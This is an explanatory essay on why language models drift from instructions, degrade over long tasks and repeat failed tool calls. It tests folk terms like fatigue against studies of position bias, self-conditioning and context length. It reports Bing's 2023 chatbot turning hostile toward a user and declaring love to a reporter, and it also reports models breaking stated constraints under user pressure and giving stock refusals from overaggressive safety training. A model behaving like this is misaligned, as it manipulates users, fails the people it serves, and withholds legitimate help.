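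So the technical term encourages the same mistake as "listening". *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites Patel and colleagues, who borrow another psychological term when they say that these models lack "executive control", the capacity to strengthen task-relevant focus when other material interferes. This may be a good description, but to explain drift better than dilution does, it would have to yield a prediction that dilution doesn't, such as that distracting text does more harm than the same amount of bland text.

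### Models that can recite the rule they are breaking

A person who had stopped listening to an instruction couldn't repeat it. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could repeat theirs. Each model wrote a proposal from a research brief with five to eight hard constraints, then revised it over six turns as a scripted user asked it to make the idea more novel, strengthen the design or add a component. After each of the first five turns, the experimenter copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to restate the constraints word for word.

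The models restated the constraints almost perfectly, but many of their final proposals departed from them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of runs with a correct restatement but a stretched or broken constraint ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. A stricter judge, GPT-5.4, put the range at 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of these departures were mild, with Opus rating 91% of them as stretches. But human raters, who didn't know which model or condition they were rating, found an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in one go and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

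The user's pressure weakened the models' adherence to the constraints more than the number of turns did. When the scripted user only said "Continue", the models kept to the constraints better, by about a third of a point on a four-point scale. "Gave in" would be a better folk term here than "stopped listening", because the models resemble an employee who can recite the budget limit but exceeds it because the boss keeps asking for extras.

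These results are evidence against forgetting in the ordinary sense but are compatible with dilution. A request to restate the constraints refers to them directly, so the model probably gives them high attention scores while it answers. The constraints could receive a much smaller share of attention when the user asks for another component, because that request doesn't refer to them directly. Kruthof also kept the conversation short, at six turns, to separate drift from forgetting.

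Some apparent drift may come from an unclear instruction. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes simulations in which a model had to pursue a goal with a budget. GPT-5-Mini adhered imperfectly to its goal under the original system prompt, but it consistently adhered perfectly when the prompt stated that the budget included the stocks it already held. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all. When a model seems to have stopped following an instruction, it may help to check first whether the instruction was clear.

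### Saying it again

Repeating the instruction is the natural remedy for someone who isn't listening, and it worked for Li and colleagues, especially in later turns. A more recent experiment shows that it can also go badly wrong. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, copy a code, keep a running count, and report whether the code had appeared before.

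Without added text, the model never lost count in 8,000 steps. When Serval repeated the rules before every record, the model made mistakes about duplicates within 25 steps in all eight runs. A block of irrelevant text before every record made it lose count in all 20 runs. That block had lengthened a typical prompt by only about 14% at step 100, so total length is not a good explanation. A shorter, relevant list of the codes already seen also made the model lose count in every run.

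A short line before each message stating the correct current count helped. When the irrelevant text was present, 15 of 20 runs lost count without this line and none did with it. Serval's program supplied the number, so the model didn't have to work it out, and the result comes from one fairly small model with its reasoning switched off. Still, "It isn't listening" suggests repeating the rules, when the model may need an updated statement of the task's current state.

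Asking the model to repeat the instruction back is less promising as a check, because Kruthof's models passed almost every time. It also had mixed results as a remedy. Pausing twice to have the model reflect on the brief reduced violations in some models but not in others.

### Lost in the middle

A model can also fail to use a passage because of its position. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. Models tended to do best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle, so plotting accuracy against position gave a U-shaped curve.

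GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1% when given no passages. It did worse than with no passages when the right one was in the middle of 20 or 30. If the model had only overlooked the middle passage, it should have relied on what it knew from training and scored about 56%. It may have scored lower because the other passages were search results on related topics, which could mislead it, and because the prompt told it to use only the passages provided.

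Position also mattered in a simpler task with no misleading passages. Liu and colleagues gave models a long list of paired random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. Some models, such as Claude 1.3, did this almost perfectly at any position, but one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position in a list of 300 pairs. It got every answer right when the question came both before and after the list. Repeating the question this way hardly helped on the Wikipedia task, probably because finding the passage was only part of the difficulty.

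Instruction drift is compatible with position effects. Models follow a system prompt less closely as the context grows, even though it stands at the very beginning, where they should use it best. Position effects are differences between places within one context, whereas dilution is a difference between short and long contexts. The beginning can be the best place in a context of 100,000 tokens and still be a worse place than it was at 1,000.

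### Where the U-shape comes from

Most language models use causal masking, which means that each token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The first token therefore feeds into the computation at every later position, both directly and through the tokens in between, which favors the beginning of the text. Models also have residual connections, which copy each token's state from one layer to the next and add new information to it. Because the model computes the next word at the last token, these connections give that token a strong direct influence on the prediction.

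According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), these two features are enough to produce a U-shaped pattern, in which tokens at the start and end of the context influence the output more than those in the middle. The paper derives this pattern mathematically for an untrained network with no position encoding, which gives a model information about each token's position. It also compares untrained and trained networks and finds that standard training doesn't remove the weaker influence of the middle.

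Other researchers attribute more of the position bias to training and position encodings. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of causal masking, residual connections and position encodings, and find that their combination often, but not always, produces a U-shaped bias. In small experiments, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that causal masking alone favored the beginning. Accuracy was U-shaped when the training data placed the answer equally often in first and last position, but not when the data had no such bias.

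The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because influence on the output is different from accuracy at a task. An architecture can make the middle harder to use without making it unusable, and whether a model learns to use it can depend on the training data. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) states that it does not prove that masking and residual connections always produce the effect, and it leaves open whether its measures predict the accuracy of large commercial models. The architecture probably creates a tendency to underuse the middle, and training determines how noticeable that tendency is.

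### When length alone does the damage

Dilution and position don't explain all of the decline in performance on long inputs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) added thousands of tokens of filler between the facts and the question in problems that models solve easily. They also asked the models to recite the facts and the question exactly. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems without an error, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

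The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still dropped. In one example, a model had to work out $x_3$ from $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it correctly wrote that $x_2$ equals 100, but a few lines later it wrote that it couldn't determine $x_3$ because it didn't have the value of $x_2$.

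Next they moved the facts to the end, directly before the question, which is one of the best positions. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, another small open model. Finally, they masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it. The attention weights were then shared among the same tokens as in the short version, so the filler could not dilute them. Llama's score on a set of programming problems still fell from 57.3% to 7.3% when 30,000 masked tokens stood between the facts and the question.

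The masked filler changes only the distance between the facts and the question in the position encoding. Du and colleagues link the drop in performance to training, in which some distances are far more common than others. A model trained on few examples of related text 30,000 positions apart may handle such text badly even when nothing lies in between. No everyday psychological term predicts this, because blank pages don't tire or distract a reader, and a reader who has just recited a fact perfectly has presumably noticed it.

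One remedy is to shorten the context. Du and colleagues had the model first recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new context containing only the recitation. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method amounts to starting a fresh session with notes, and it involves no rest. It does require the model to find the right facts first, which is often the hard part in real work.

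### How much of this remains in current models

Larger and newer models seem to suffer less from length. Du and colleagues also tried blank filler on three commercial models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still summed numbers perfectly with 30,000 spaces inserted, and Gemini did better on school mathematics with the spaces than without them. Most other scores fell, usually by a few points. Those models are well behind the current ones. However, Kruthof found that several models from 2026 depart from constraints within six turns, though GPT-5.4 did so much less than the others.

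The evidence on position is older and comes largely from 2023 models and tiny networks trained for the purpose, so it is unclear how strongly the largest current models show the U-shape. Greater size doesn't necessarily remove it. In the Llama 2 family, Liu and colleagues found that the smallest model favored only the end of the context, while the two larger ones showed the full U-shape. Anyone who relies on a model to use a clause in the middle of a long contract would do well to test the model on similar documents.

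### The comparison with human memory

People who hear a list of words and try to recall it do best with the first and last items, which psychologists call the serial position effect. Liu and colleagues noted that their curve resembles this effect, and found the resemblance somewhat surprising because the attention mechanism can in principle reach any token equally well.

The resemblance may not be a coincidence. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small language models from scratch on two classic memory tests. Free recall required the model to reproduce a list of 64 nouns in any order, while running span required only the last few, up to seven. Models that learned free recall tended to begin at the start of the list and continue in order, as people do, while models that learned running span were best at the most recent items. When the two smaller models learned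 both tasks together, their accuracy was U-shaped, higher for items at the start and end of the list than for those in the middle.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the U-shape is an adaptation to the demands of a task. Recent information is often more useful than old information, which favors the end of a list. For tasks where everything matters equally, starting at the beginning is a good strategy, according to earlier theoretical work on human recall. This makes the comparison with humans testable, since it predicts that a model's curve should change with its training tasks, as it did in these experiments.

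But the models' architecture and size also mattered. T5, which can read a list in both directions, learned free recall without favoring the beginning. Disrupting the attention sinks removed the advantage of the first items and hurt recall of the whole list, but barely affected running span. The largest of the three models, with about a billion parameters, recalled the combined lists almost perfectly, so its accuracy showed hardly any U-shape, although it still tended to start recalling from either end.

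A common explanation for why people best remember the first and last items in a list is that they have more chance to rehearse the first items and still hold the last ones in short-term memory. This explanation predicts that timing affects recall, but a pause between tokens makes no difference to a language model.

| Prediction from human memory | Does it carry over to models? |
|---|---|
| The first and last items do best | Often, though some models show only one of the two advantages or neither |
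| Recall starts at the beginning and runs forward | Yes, in small models trained on free recall |
| Knowing the question in advance helps | Yes for looking up an identifier, hardly for questions about documents |
| A slower presentation helps people rehearse | No, because the same tokens give the same result at any speed |
| The advantage of the last items fades during a pause | No, although adding more text after them can remove it |
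| Blank space in the material does no harm | No, at least in small models |

The last three predictions fail because the causes differ. Some practical advice still applies because it depends only on the shape of the curve. For both human audiences and models, it is sensible to put the most important passage first or last and to leave out unnecessary material.

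## Errors that pile up in long tasks, and the word fatigue

An agent often makes more mistakes on its hundredth step than on its tenth, and sometimes it keeps repeating the same one. People also make more mistakes after working for a long time, so it is natural to call the agent "tired". The context's growing length explains only part of this decline. Psychologists have studied mental fatigue for more than a century, so we can compare roughly what the word predicts with what happens in long tasks.

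### What fatigue does to people

When people do demanding work for a long time, their performance tends to decline, the decline spreads to other tasks, and both rest and incentives can help. *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* (Mangin, Audiffren and colleagues, 2022) reports both the decline and its spread in one experiment. Participants spent about 30 minutes on a version of the Stroop task, in which color words appear in ink of a different color and a shape on the screen shows whether to read the word or name the ink. Their combined score for speed and accuracy was 3% worse in the last quarter of the session than in the first. They then squeezed a handgrip until exhaustion, and gave up about 8% sooner than they did after watching a documentary. People who declined more on the first task also tended to lose more on the second, though the correlation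 was weak (0.27).

Fatigue may not have been the whole cause of the decline on the Stroop task, which was somewhat more strongly associated with reported boredom (0.33) than with reported fatigue (0.23). Fatigue can also impair a later task without a visible decline in the one that caused it. The participants in *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control* showed no decline during 32 minutes of demanding work, but according to the editorial *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue*, they did worse on an arm-pointing task afterwards.

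Researchers have not settled how rest helps people. Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues (2022), in *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, divide the theories into two families. In resource theories, work drains something that rest refills. In satiation theories, people get fed up with the work, and a break gives them some distance from it. Schumann and colleagues write that even the shortest pauses in continuous work typically improve performance. But Csathó, Van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Response conflicts in visually guided movements under mental fatigue*, cite a review that found breaks of under ten minutes mainly relieve the feeling of fatigue and are unlikely to improve performance afterwards. These claims are hard to reconcile, though both imply that a pause benefits the person in some way.

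Csathó and colleagues also tested an incentive. Participants pointed at targets with a mouse for about 30 minutes and gradually took longer to start moving. They then received a 20-second message promising that the experiment would end much earlier if they became faster and more accurate. They sped up but felt just as tired, and in the hardest trials they did not regain the speed they had lost. *Fatigue in multiple sclerosis* describes a growing literature in which rewards reverse the effects of time on task, and in *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance* a reward also lowered people's ratings of their fatigue. By contrast, Gergelyfi, Jacob and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity* that fatigue and motivation are separate, after tiring people with two hours of Sudoku and varying how much money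 they could earn.

CNRS's *Origins and consequences of cognitive fatigue* (2025), a seminar abstract, points out that computers can play chess for as long as they are plugged in. It proposes that people tire because potentially toxic by-products build up in the brain and make mental control harder. *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control* (2022) offers evidence for this from magnetic resonance spectroscopy. On this account, a tired person may perform as well as ever and show fatigue only by preferring rewards that come quickly and take little effort, which accuracy tests would miss.

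In a language model with fixed weights, only text builds up during a session. If the model shows something like fatigue, the cause must be the content, length or arrangement of that text.

### A task that is easy at every step

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a long task in which no single step is hard. The context contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

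The tests covered open models from two families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

This alone doesn't show that anything got worse. If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability $p$, and a single mistake spoils the run, it completes $H$ turns with probability $p^H$. The longest run it can complete with success rate $s$ is therefore

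$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $s = 0.5$, a model that gets 99% of turns right lasts 69 turns, and one that gets 99.9% right lasts 693. A model with a constant accuracy of 95.5% would last only 15. Sinha and colleagues use the formula mainly to argue that small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. The formula also implies that long tasks go wrong more often than short ones even for a worker who never tires, so a failure late in a task is not evidence of fatigue.

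Testing for fatigue requires scoring each turn separately. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the run went on, which resembles fatigue and means that a constant error rate can't fully explain the errors.

But the decline depended on the task. When the models only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two, they stayed close to perfect over long runs. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. Time on task was similar in all these cases, so it can't cause the decline by itself. Accuracy declined when a model had to carry a result from one turn to the next, and so rely on its own earlier output.

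### Editing the history

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the falling accuracy: context length and self-conditioning, in which a model's past mistakes make new ones more likely. In an ordinary run, context length and the number of past mistakes grow together.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They varied the share of wrong answers while keeping the length the same, then measured how often the model got turn 100 right.

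Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so some of the decline came from length. Larger models lost less accuracy as length increased. Three with more than 200 billion parameters each (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a fully correct history.

Errors in the history lowered accuracy in all these models, and more errors lowered it further. The larger models were, if anything, more sensitive to the errors. Making a model bigger largely solves the problem of length but not self-conditioning, so the two are different problems.

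This result is hard to explain as fatigue. The experimenters had written the earlier answers, so by turn 100 the model hadn't done the work that was supposed to have tired it. The correct and faulty histories also had the same number of turns and the same amount of text. A rested clerk who is handed a ledger with the first 99 lines filled in by someone else might be misled by mistakes on those lines but has no reason to be tired.

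People who see a page of their own mistakes may lose heart and do worse, but "discouraged" describes that better than "fatigued". Calling a model discouraged would still need to give us a prediction that self-conditioning doesn't.

Self-conditioning follows from how these models learn from context. The prompt in the experiment begins with worked examples for the model to imitate. The model's own earlier answers follow in the same format, and it imitates those too, whether they are right or wrong. Sinha and colleagues also compare the effect to a drift in persona, toward "a personality that makes errors". Their experiment can't distinguish between a model that copies a pattern of mistakes and one that continues the text of a careless character.

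After a correct record of 99 turns, the very large models hardly began to make mistakes. This counts against the idea of a tired character, because a correct record also depicts someone who has been adding numbers for a long time, and a model playing that person should start to make mistakes.

### Removing the effect

Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, to train some models to write out reasoning before they answer. Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models in this "thinking" mode. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

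Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. The software also removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, so the model works through each turn more independently. When they read the reasoning, they found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to think step by step wasn't enough, since errors in the history still lowered the accuracy of the Gemma3 models. This version of the experiment was harder to control, though, because the experimenters also had to fabricate the earlier reasoning.

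Sinha and colleagues told the models to verify their previous total before each new step, as a manager might tell a tired employee to double-check everything, but it worked poorly. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but the checking filled up their context windows sooner, and then their accuracy collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

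Hiding the old mistakes worked better. When the model was given only the most recent turns, it kept going for longer, and the fewer turns it was given, the better it did. The older turns can be dropped in this task because each new total depends only on the last one. An agent that still needs its reason for rejecting a fix two hours ago can't drop everything but the last few messages.

These experiments did not test whether a rest or a reward would help. A pause that leaves the context unchanged can't alter the model's behavior, because the output distribution $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$ depends only on the weights and the context. The prediction about incentives remains open for this kind of task, though the results of promising tips to a supposedly lazy GPT-4 Turbo in Aider's prompt are not encouraging.

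### Tired, or unable to reason?

Errors that pile up in a long task can also be mistaken for poor reasoning. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles that needed more and more steps, found that the models eventually failed, and concluded that their reasoning was partly an illusion. Sinha and colleagues object that the models followed the correct plan for many steps before they went wrong. The models evidently knew the plan, so they probably failed in carrying it out. The running-sum task supports this reading, because models still fail at it when they are given the plan and all the knowledge they need.

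How long a task a model can complete accurately also depends heavily on whether it can write out its work. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't get past six words. R1, a thinking model built on it, managed more than 100, Claude-4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far ahead of them.

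This shows that failing at a long task is poor evidence that the models can't reason well on other problems, though it doesn't prove that they can. Calling a model "tired" and saying it "can't reason" are similar mistakes. Both attribute a failure to carry a result forward to a missing general ability, one the model either lost during the session or never had.

The running-sum task is artificial, and success on it doesn't guarantee success in real work, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of agents that had failed on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to infer the cause from the outcome. An agent that repeats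 a bad search may be copying its earlier search, or it may have failed to find a better one.

### Calling the same tool again

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied a small part of this problem. Agents act by writing calls to tools, such as a search or a calendar. When a call fails, the software usually adds both the call and the error message to the context and lets the model try again. Many users have watched an agent respond by repeating exactly the same call, which in a person would look like exhaustion or stubbornness.

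Gumaan measured how likely a model was to write a faulty call $a$, for example one with a missing argument, before and after the failure appeared in the context. The difference is the corrective gain:

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid c) - \log \pi(a \mid c')$$

Here $c$ is the context before the attempt, and $c'$ is the same context with the failed call and its error message added. If the model learns from the failure, the call becomes less likely and $G$ is positive. In all six models that Gumaan tested, $G$ was negative on average. The odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of about 2.8. When the model had to choose among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

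To test whether the models had simply failed to understand the error messages, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. Even then, having the call in the context accounted for 83% of the increase. Marking the call as a failure slightly raised the chance of a repeat in simulated tool use, probably because the error message names the tool again, and slightly lowered it in program repair. The models did take some account of error messages, but not nearly enough to offset the influence of the text they had just written.

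This suggests different remedies from those people would try on a colleague. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and stopped exact repeats.

More surprisingly, deleting the failed attempt and trying again produced the most repeats of any method Gumaan tested, 2.6 times as many as the usual method, without changing how often the agent completed its task. The deletion restored the context that had led to the bad call. If the program always picks the most likely token, the same context produces the same call.

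That need not conflict with the better results Sinha and colleagues got by hiding old turns, because each turn in their task brings a new word, so a trimmed context is never quite the same as the one before. Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure has to differ from the one before it, and that the difference must not be the failed call itself. Anthropic's advice to clear the context and start again with a better prompt meets both conditions. Opening a fresh session with the same prompt to give the agent a rest meets only the second, because it removes the failed call but restores the context that led to it.

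Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the copied call influenced the larger ones less. Today's large agents probably make better use of error messages. But in the running-sum task, larger models still showed self-conditioning, so we can't assume the problem will go away as models grow.

### One ability fades and another doesn't

People usually think of fatigue as general, so a long morning of accounts should also make someone worse at correspondence. Serval's experiment with 400 records makes it possible to look for a similar general decline in a model, because it scored several of Qwen3-8B's abilities separately within the same runs.

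| Ability | From early to late in the run | With irrelevant text before each record |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a repeated code | Errors rise from 0.19% to 1.1% of steps | No clear change |
| Copying the code and adding | Errors stay around 0.4% to 0.5% of steps | No clear change |
| Keeping count | No errors in 8,000 steps | Goes wrong in 20 of 20 runs |

A second machine gave almost the same results. Someone who looked only at the first row could call the model tired, but by the same reasoning the third row would justify calling it tireless. A paragraph of irrelevant prose ruined the ability that had shown no weakness, but had little effect on copying and adding.

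This uneven pattern doesn't rule out fatigue, because human fatigue is uneven too. Csathó and colleagues expected their participants to get worse mainly at difficult movements, where the target jumped after the movement had started. Instead, the participants slowed down on the simple movements and did as well as before on the difficult ones.

The rise in duplicate errors combines several changes, none of which looks like a general decline in performance. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half of the run and 4 of 100 in the second, so it got no worse with time at those distances. Many of the late misses involved codes from 150 or 300 steps back, which couldn't occur early in the run. After step 200, the model missed 20 of 80 repeats at a distance of 150 steps but only 8 of 80 at a distance of 300. This could be a position effect, since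 a record from 300 steps back is near the start of the context, but the experiment wasn't designed to show that.

The other late errors were false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as a repeat. It made 1 such error among 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 among 3,740 after it. Serval notes that this is compatible with interference, the term memory researchers use when stored items get in the way of one another. The more codes there are in the context, the more of them resemble the new one. This psychological term fits the error fairly well, and it implies that false alarms should depend on how many similar codes the model has seen, whereas fatigue implies that they should depend on how long it has been working. An experiment with 400 steps and very few distinct codes could test the two explanations against each other.

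### Why the count held, and how it broke

The perfect count is less impressive than it looks. Shortly after step 100, Serval changed the count in the model's latest answer to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected itself. When a line before each later message stated the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

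The model seems to have kept count by reading its last number and adding one. This works as long as the last number is right, but any mistake carries forward indefinitely. The same reliance on earlier output that keeps the count going also damages the running sum, which fails sooner because each turn requires a lookup and an addition of larger numbers, giving errors more chances to enter the history.

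With the irrelevant text present, the repeated reminder worked better than either neutral text of the same length or a single reminder after the first mistake. Serval could test the single reminder in 15 runs. In 8 of them, the count became correct again for at least five steps, but 4 of those runs later went wrong again. In five others, the count never became correct again. A single reminder might well be enough for a distracted person, but here a column of wrong numbers still influences the model alongside the one correct number.

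An ordinary agent would need a reliable source for such reminders, like a script that counts the records. It would also make sense to have the script do the counting from the start.

The timing of mistakes in a larger model also fits poorly with fatigue. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters made its first mistake of any kind within 25 steps in 5 of 20 runs and made none in 6 others. A worker who tires gradually should rarely fail so early. Serval treats this pattern as tentative, and 20 runs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

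### An index named after fatigue

Marwah and colleagues use "cognitive fatigue" as a technical term and measure it with their Fatigue Index, a weighted sum of three penalties, each between 0 and 1. The weights are 0.40 for lost attention to the prompt, 0.35 for unhealthy entropy and 0.25 for drift.

The attention penalty is 1 minus the share of attention that the model's last layer gives to the first 64 tokens of the prompt. The entropy penalty depends on $E$, the spread of the next-token predictions. It is zero when $E$ is in a "healthy" band from 3.8 to 5.0, and $(3.8 - E)/3.8$ when $E$ is below that band. The drift penalty is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt, rescaled to at most 1.

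Suppose a model gives 0.05 of its attention to the prompt, has an entropy of 1.9, and has drifted by 0.6. The attention penalty is 0.95. The entropy is half of the lower limit, so its penalty is 0.5. The index is then

$$0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.705$$

Marwah and colleagues' alarm switches on at 0.50 and off at 0.40, so a model in this state would trigger it. More than half of the total comes from the attention penalty. A model that ignores the prompt and has drifted as far as the scale allows scores 0.65 even if its entropy is healthy.

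Most of the results come from OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, answering three sets of questions. Its average index was between 0.81 and 0.83, far above the alarm level. The index rose sharply within the first five tokens and then climbed more slowly, whereas a person would not be exhausted after five words. The answers were also at most 120 tokens long, or roughly 90 words, so these experiments have little bearing on an agent that has been working for an hour.

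The healthy band is also a problem because the nine average entropies that Marwah and colleagues report, one per model, all fall below it. Some chat models, such as TinyLlama at 1.43, are far below. Low entropy can mean that a model is stuck in a loop, but it can also mean that the next word is easy to predict. A model trained to give definite answers will therefore tend to look more fatigued than one that wasn't. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that the index can give false alarms of this kind and that the band may need adjusting for each model.

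### What the index predicts

The index does predict one failure, repetition, very well. Marwah and colleagues tested how well it could tell the most repetitive quarter of answers from the rest. The usual measure for this, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | AUROC for severe repetition |
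|---|---|
| Fatigue Index | 0.976 |
| Entropy alone | 0.954 |
| Drift alone | 0.929 |
| Loss of attention to the prompt alone | 0.307 |

Entropy alone does almost as well as the full index. This isn't surprising, because a model that repeats itself usually gives its next token a very high probability, so low entropy is partly another measure of repetition. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, describing the index as a detector of repetitive, degenerate text. They say it doesn't cover factual errors or failures to follow instructions when there is no repetition.

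The index also detects repetition better than it predicts it. Its rank correlation with repetition was 0.82 to 0.86 in the three sets of questions when it was computed over the full answer (the paper's summary gives a higher figure, 0.94). The correlation fell to about 0.4 when the index was computed over only the first 20 tokens, which could still help someone stop a bad answer before it gets longer.

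The strangest result is for attention, where an AUROC of 0.307 is well below chance. This means that the most repetitive answers tended to come from models that were giving the prompt more attention than usual. Yet loss of attention has the largest weight in the index. Marwah and colleagues justify this by saying that attention to the prompt reflects how well a model follows instructions, but they acknowledge that the repetition test doesn't confirm it, and they didn't test instruction-following directly. Attention weights tracked a prompt's real influence poorly in Xiang's experiments, so giving loss of attention the largest weight in the index needs better support.

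Repetition may be another case of a model imitating its own output. Gumaan cites 2022 work by Xu and colleagues, which found that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. If this happens in these answers, the index detects a loop in which repeated text leads to more repetition, and the useful remedy is to break that loop.

Marwah and colleagues call "cognitive fatigue" an "intentional analogy" meant to make the index easier to interpret, and they warn that taking it literally could mislead users. They didn't test whether the supposed fatigue spreads to a new task, eases after a pause or responds to an incentive.

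Even so, the analogy misleads them somewhat in one case. They found that Llama-2-13B-Chat often gave stock refusals, with an average entropy of only 0.31, and called this "safety fatigue". But they attribute the refusals to overly aggressive safety training, which ended before any session began, so their explanation doesn't depend on how much work the model did during the session.

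## Chatbots that turn hostile, flattering or out of character

A chatbot can also become hostile, affectionate or far too agreeable over a conversation. People usually explain this by its mood. The rival explanation is that the model continues the kind of conversation already in its context. The best-known case, from February 2023, involves a model that is long out of date.

### Bing in February 2023

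That month Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing, and users soon began posting strange conversations. In an exchange quoted in Newman's *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI*, the chatbot accused a user of trying to deceive and annoy it, and added, "I have been a good Bing." According to *Bing Unbound*, when a New York Times reporter asked about its inner desires, the chatbot declared its love for the reporter and claimed that the reporter and the reporter's spouse didn't love each other.

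Journalists wrote about the chatbot as they might about an unstable person. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* describes it having an existential crisis and angrily ending chats after users questioned its answers. GeekWire wrote of its "split personality".

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gave a more mundane explanation. The trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, and Microsoft believed it had two causes. A very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* described the first cause in psychological terms, saying that the bot could "forget" what it was trying to answer. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was experimenting with a way to restart the conversation,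 to reduce the confusion, and a control for tone, to limit the reflection.

In another post with the same title, Microsoft announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. After five turns, the user had to clear the context and start a new topic. This probably made little difference to most people, since the vast majority found their answers within five turns.

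The cap prevented the reported problem almost by definition, because no session could reach 15 questions. Microsoft's announcement contains no count of strange replies before and after the cap. The cap would also have helped regardless of the cause, as would opening a new session.

The chatbot's changes in different directions with different people are more informative. Its replies became angry when users disputed its answers and amorous when one user asked about its desires. This fits Microsoft's second cause better than the first, because confusion about which question to answer wouldn't by itself make the replies angry or loving.

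### How a conversation shapes the next reply

Suppose a user writes, "That's wrong, you idiot." The model's training text includes many arguments, in which people often respond to insults defensively or with hostility. Post-training has made a polite reply far more likely, but a defensive or hostile reply usually still has some probability.

If the program happens to pick a slightly defensive reply, that reply becomes part of the context. The model is then continuing an argument between two irritable speakers, which makes a hostile reply more likely than before. The user may also respond in kind, which adds more hostile text. In self-conditioning on errors, wrong answers in the context similarly make further wrong answers more likely.

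Opinions and style can spread by the same process. After pages praising a policy, the next paragraph will probably favor it too, and after a run of jokes, the next message will probably be informal.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula. They filled the context with exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for example, a narcissist would. They then measured the probability $p$ that the model would answer the next question in character. With $N$ such exchanges,

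$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

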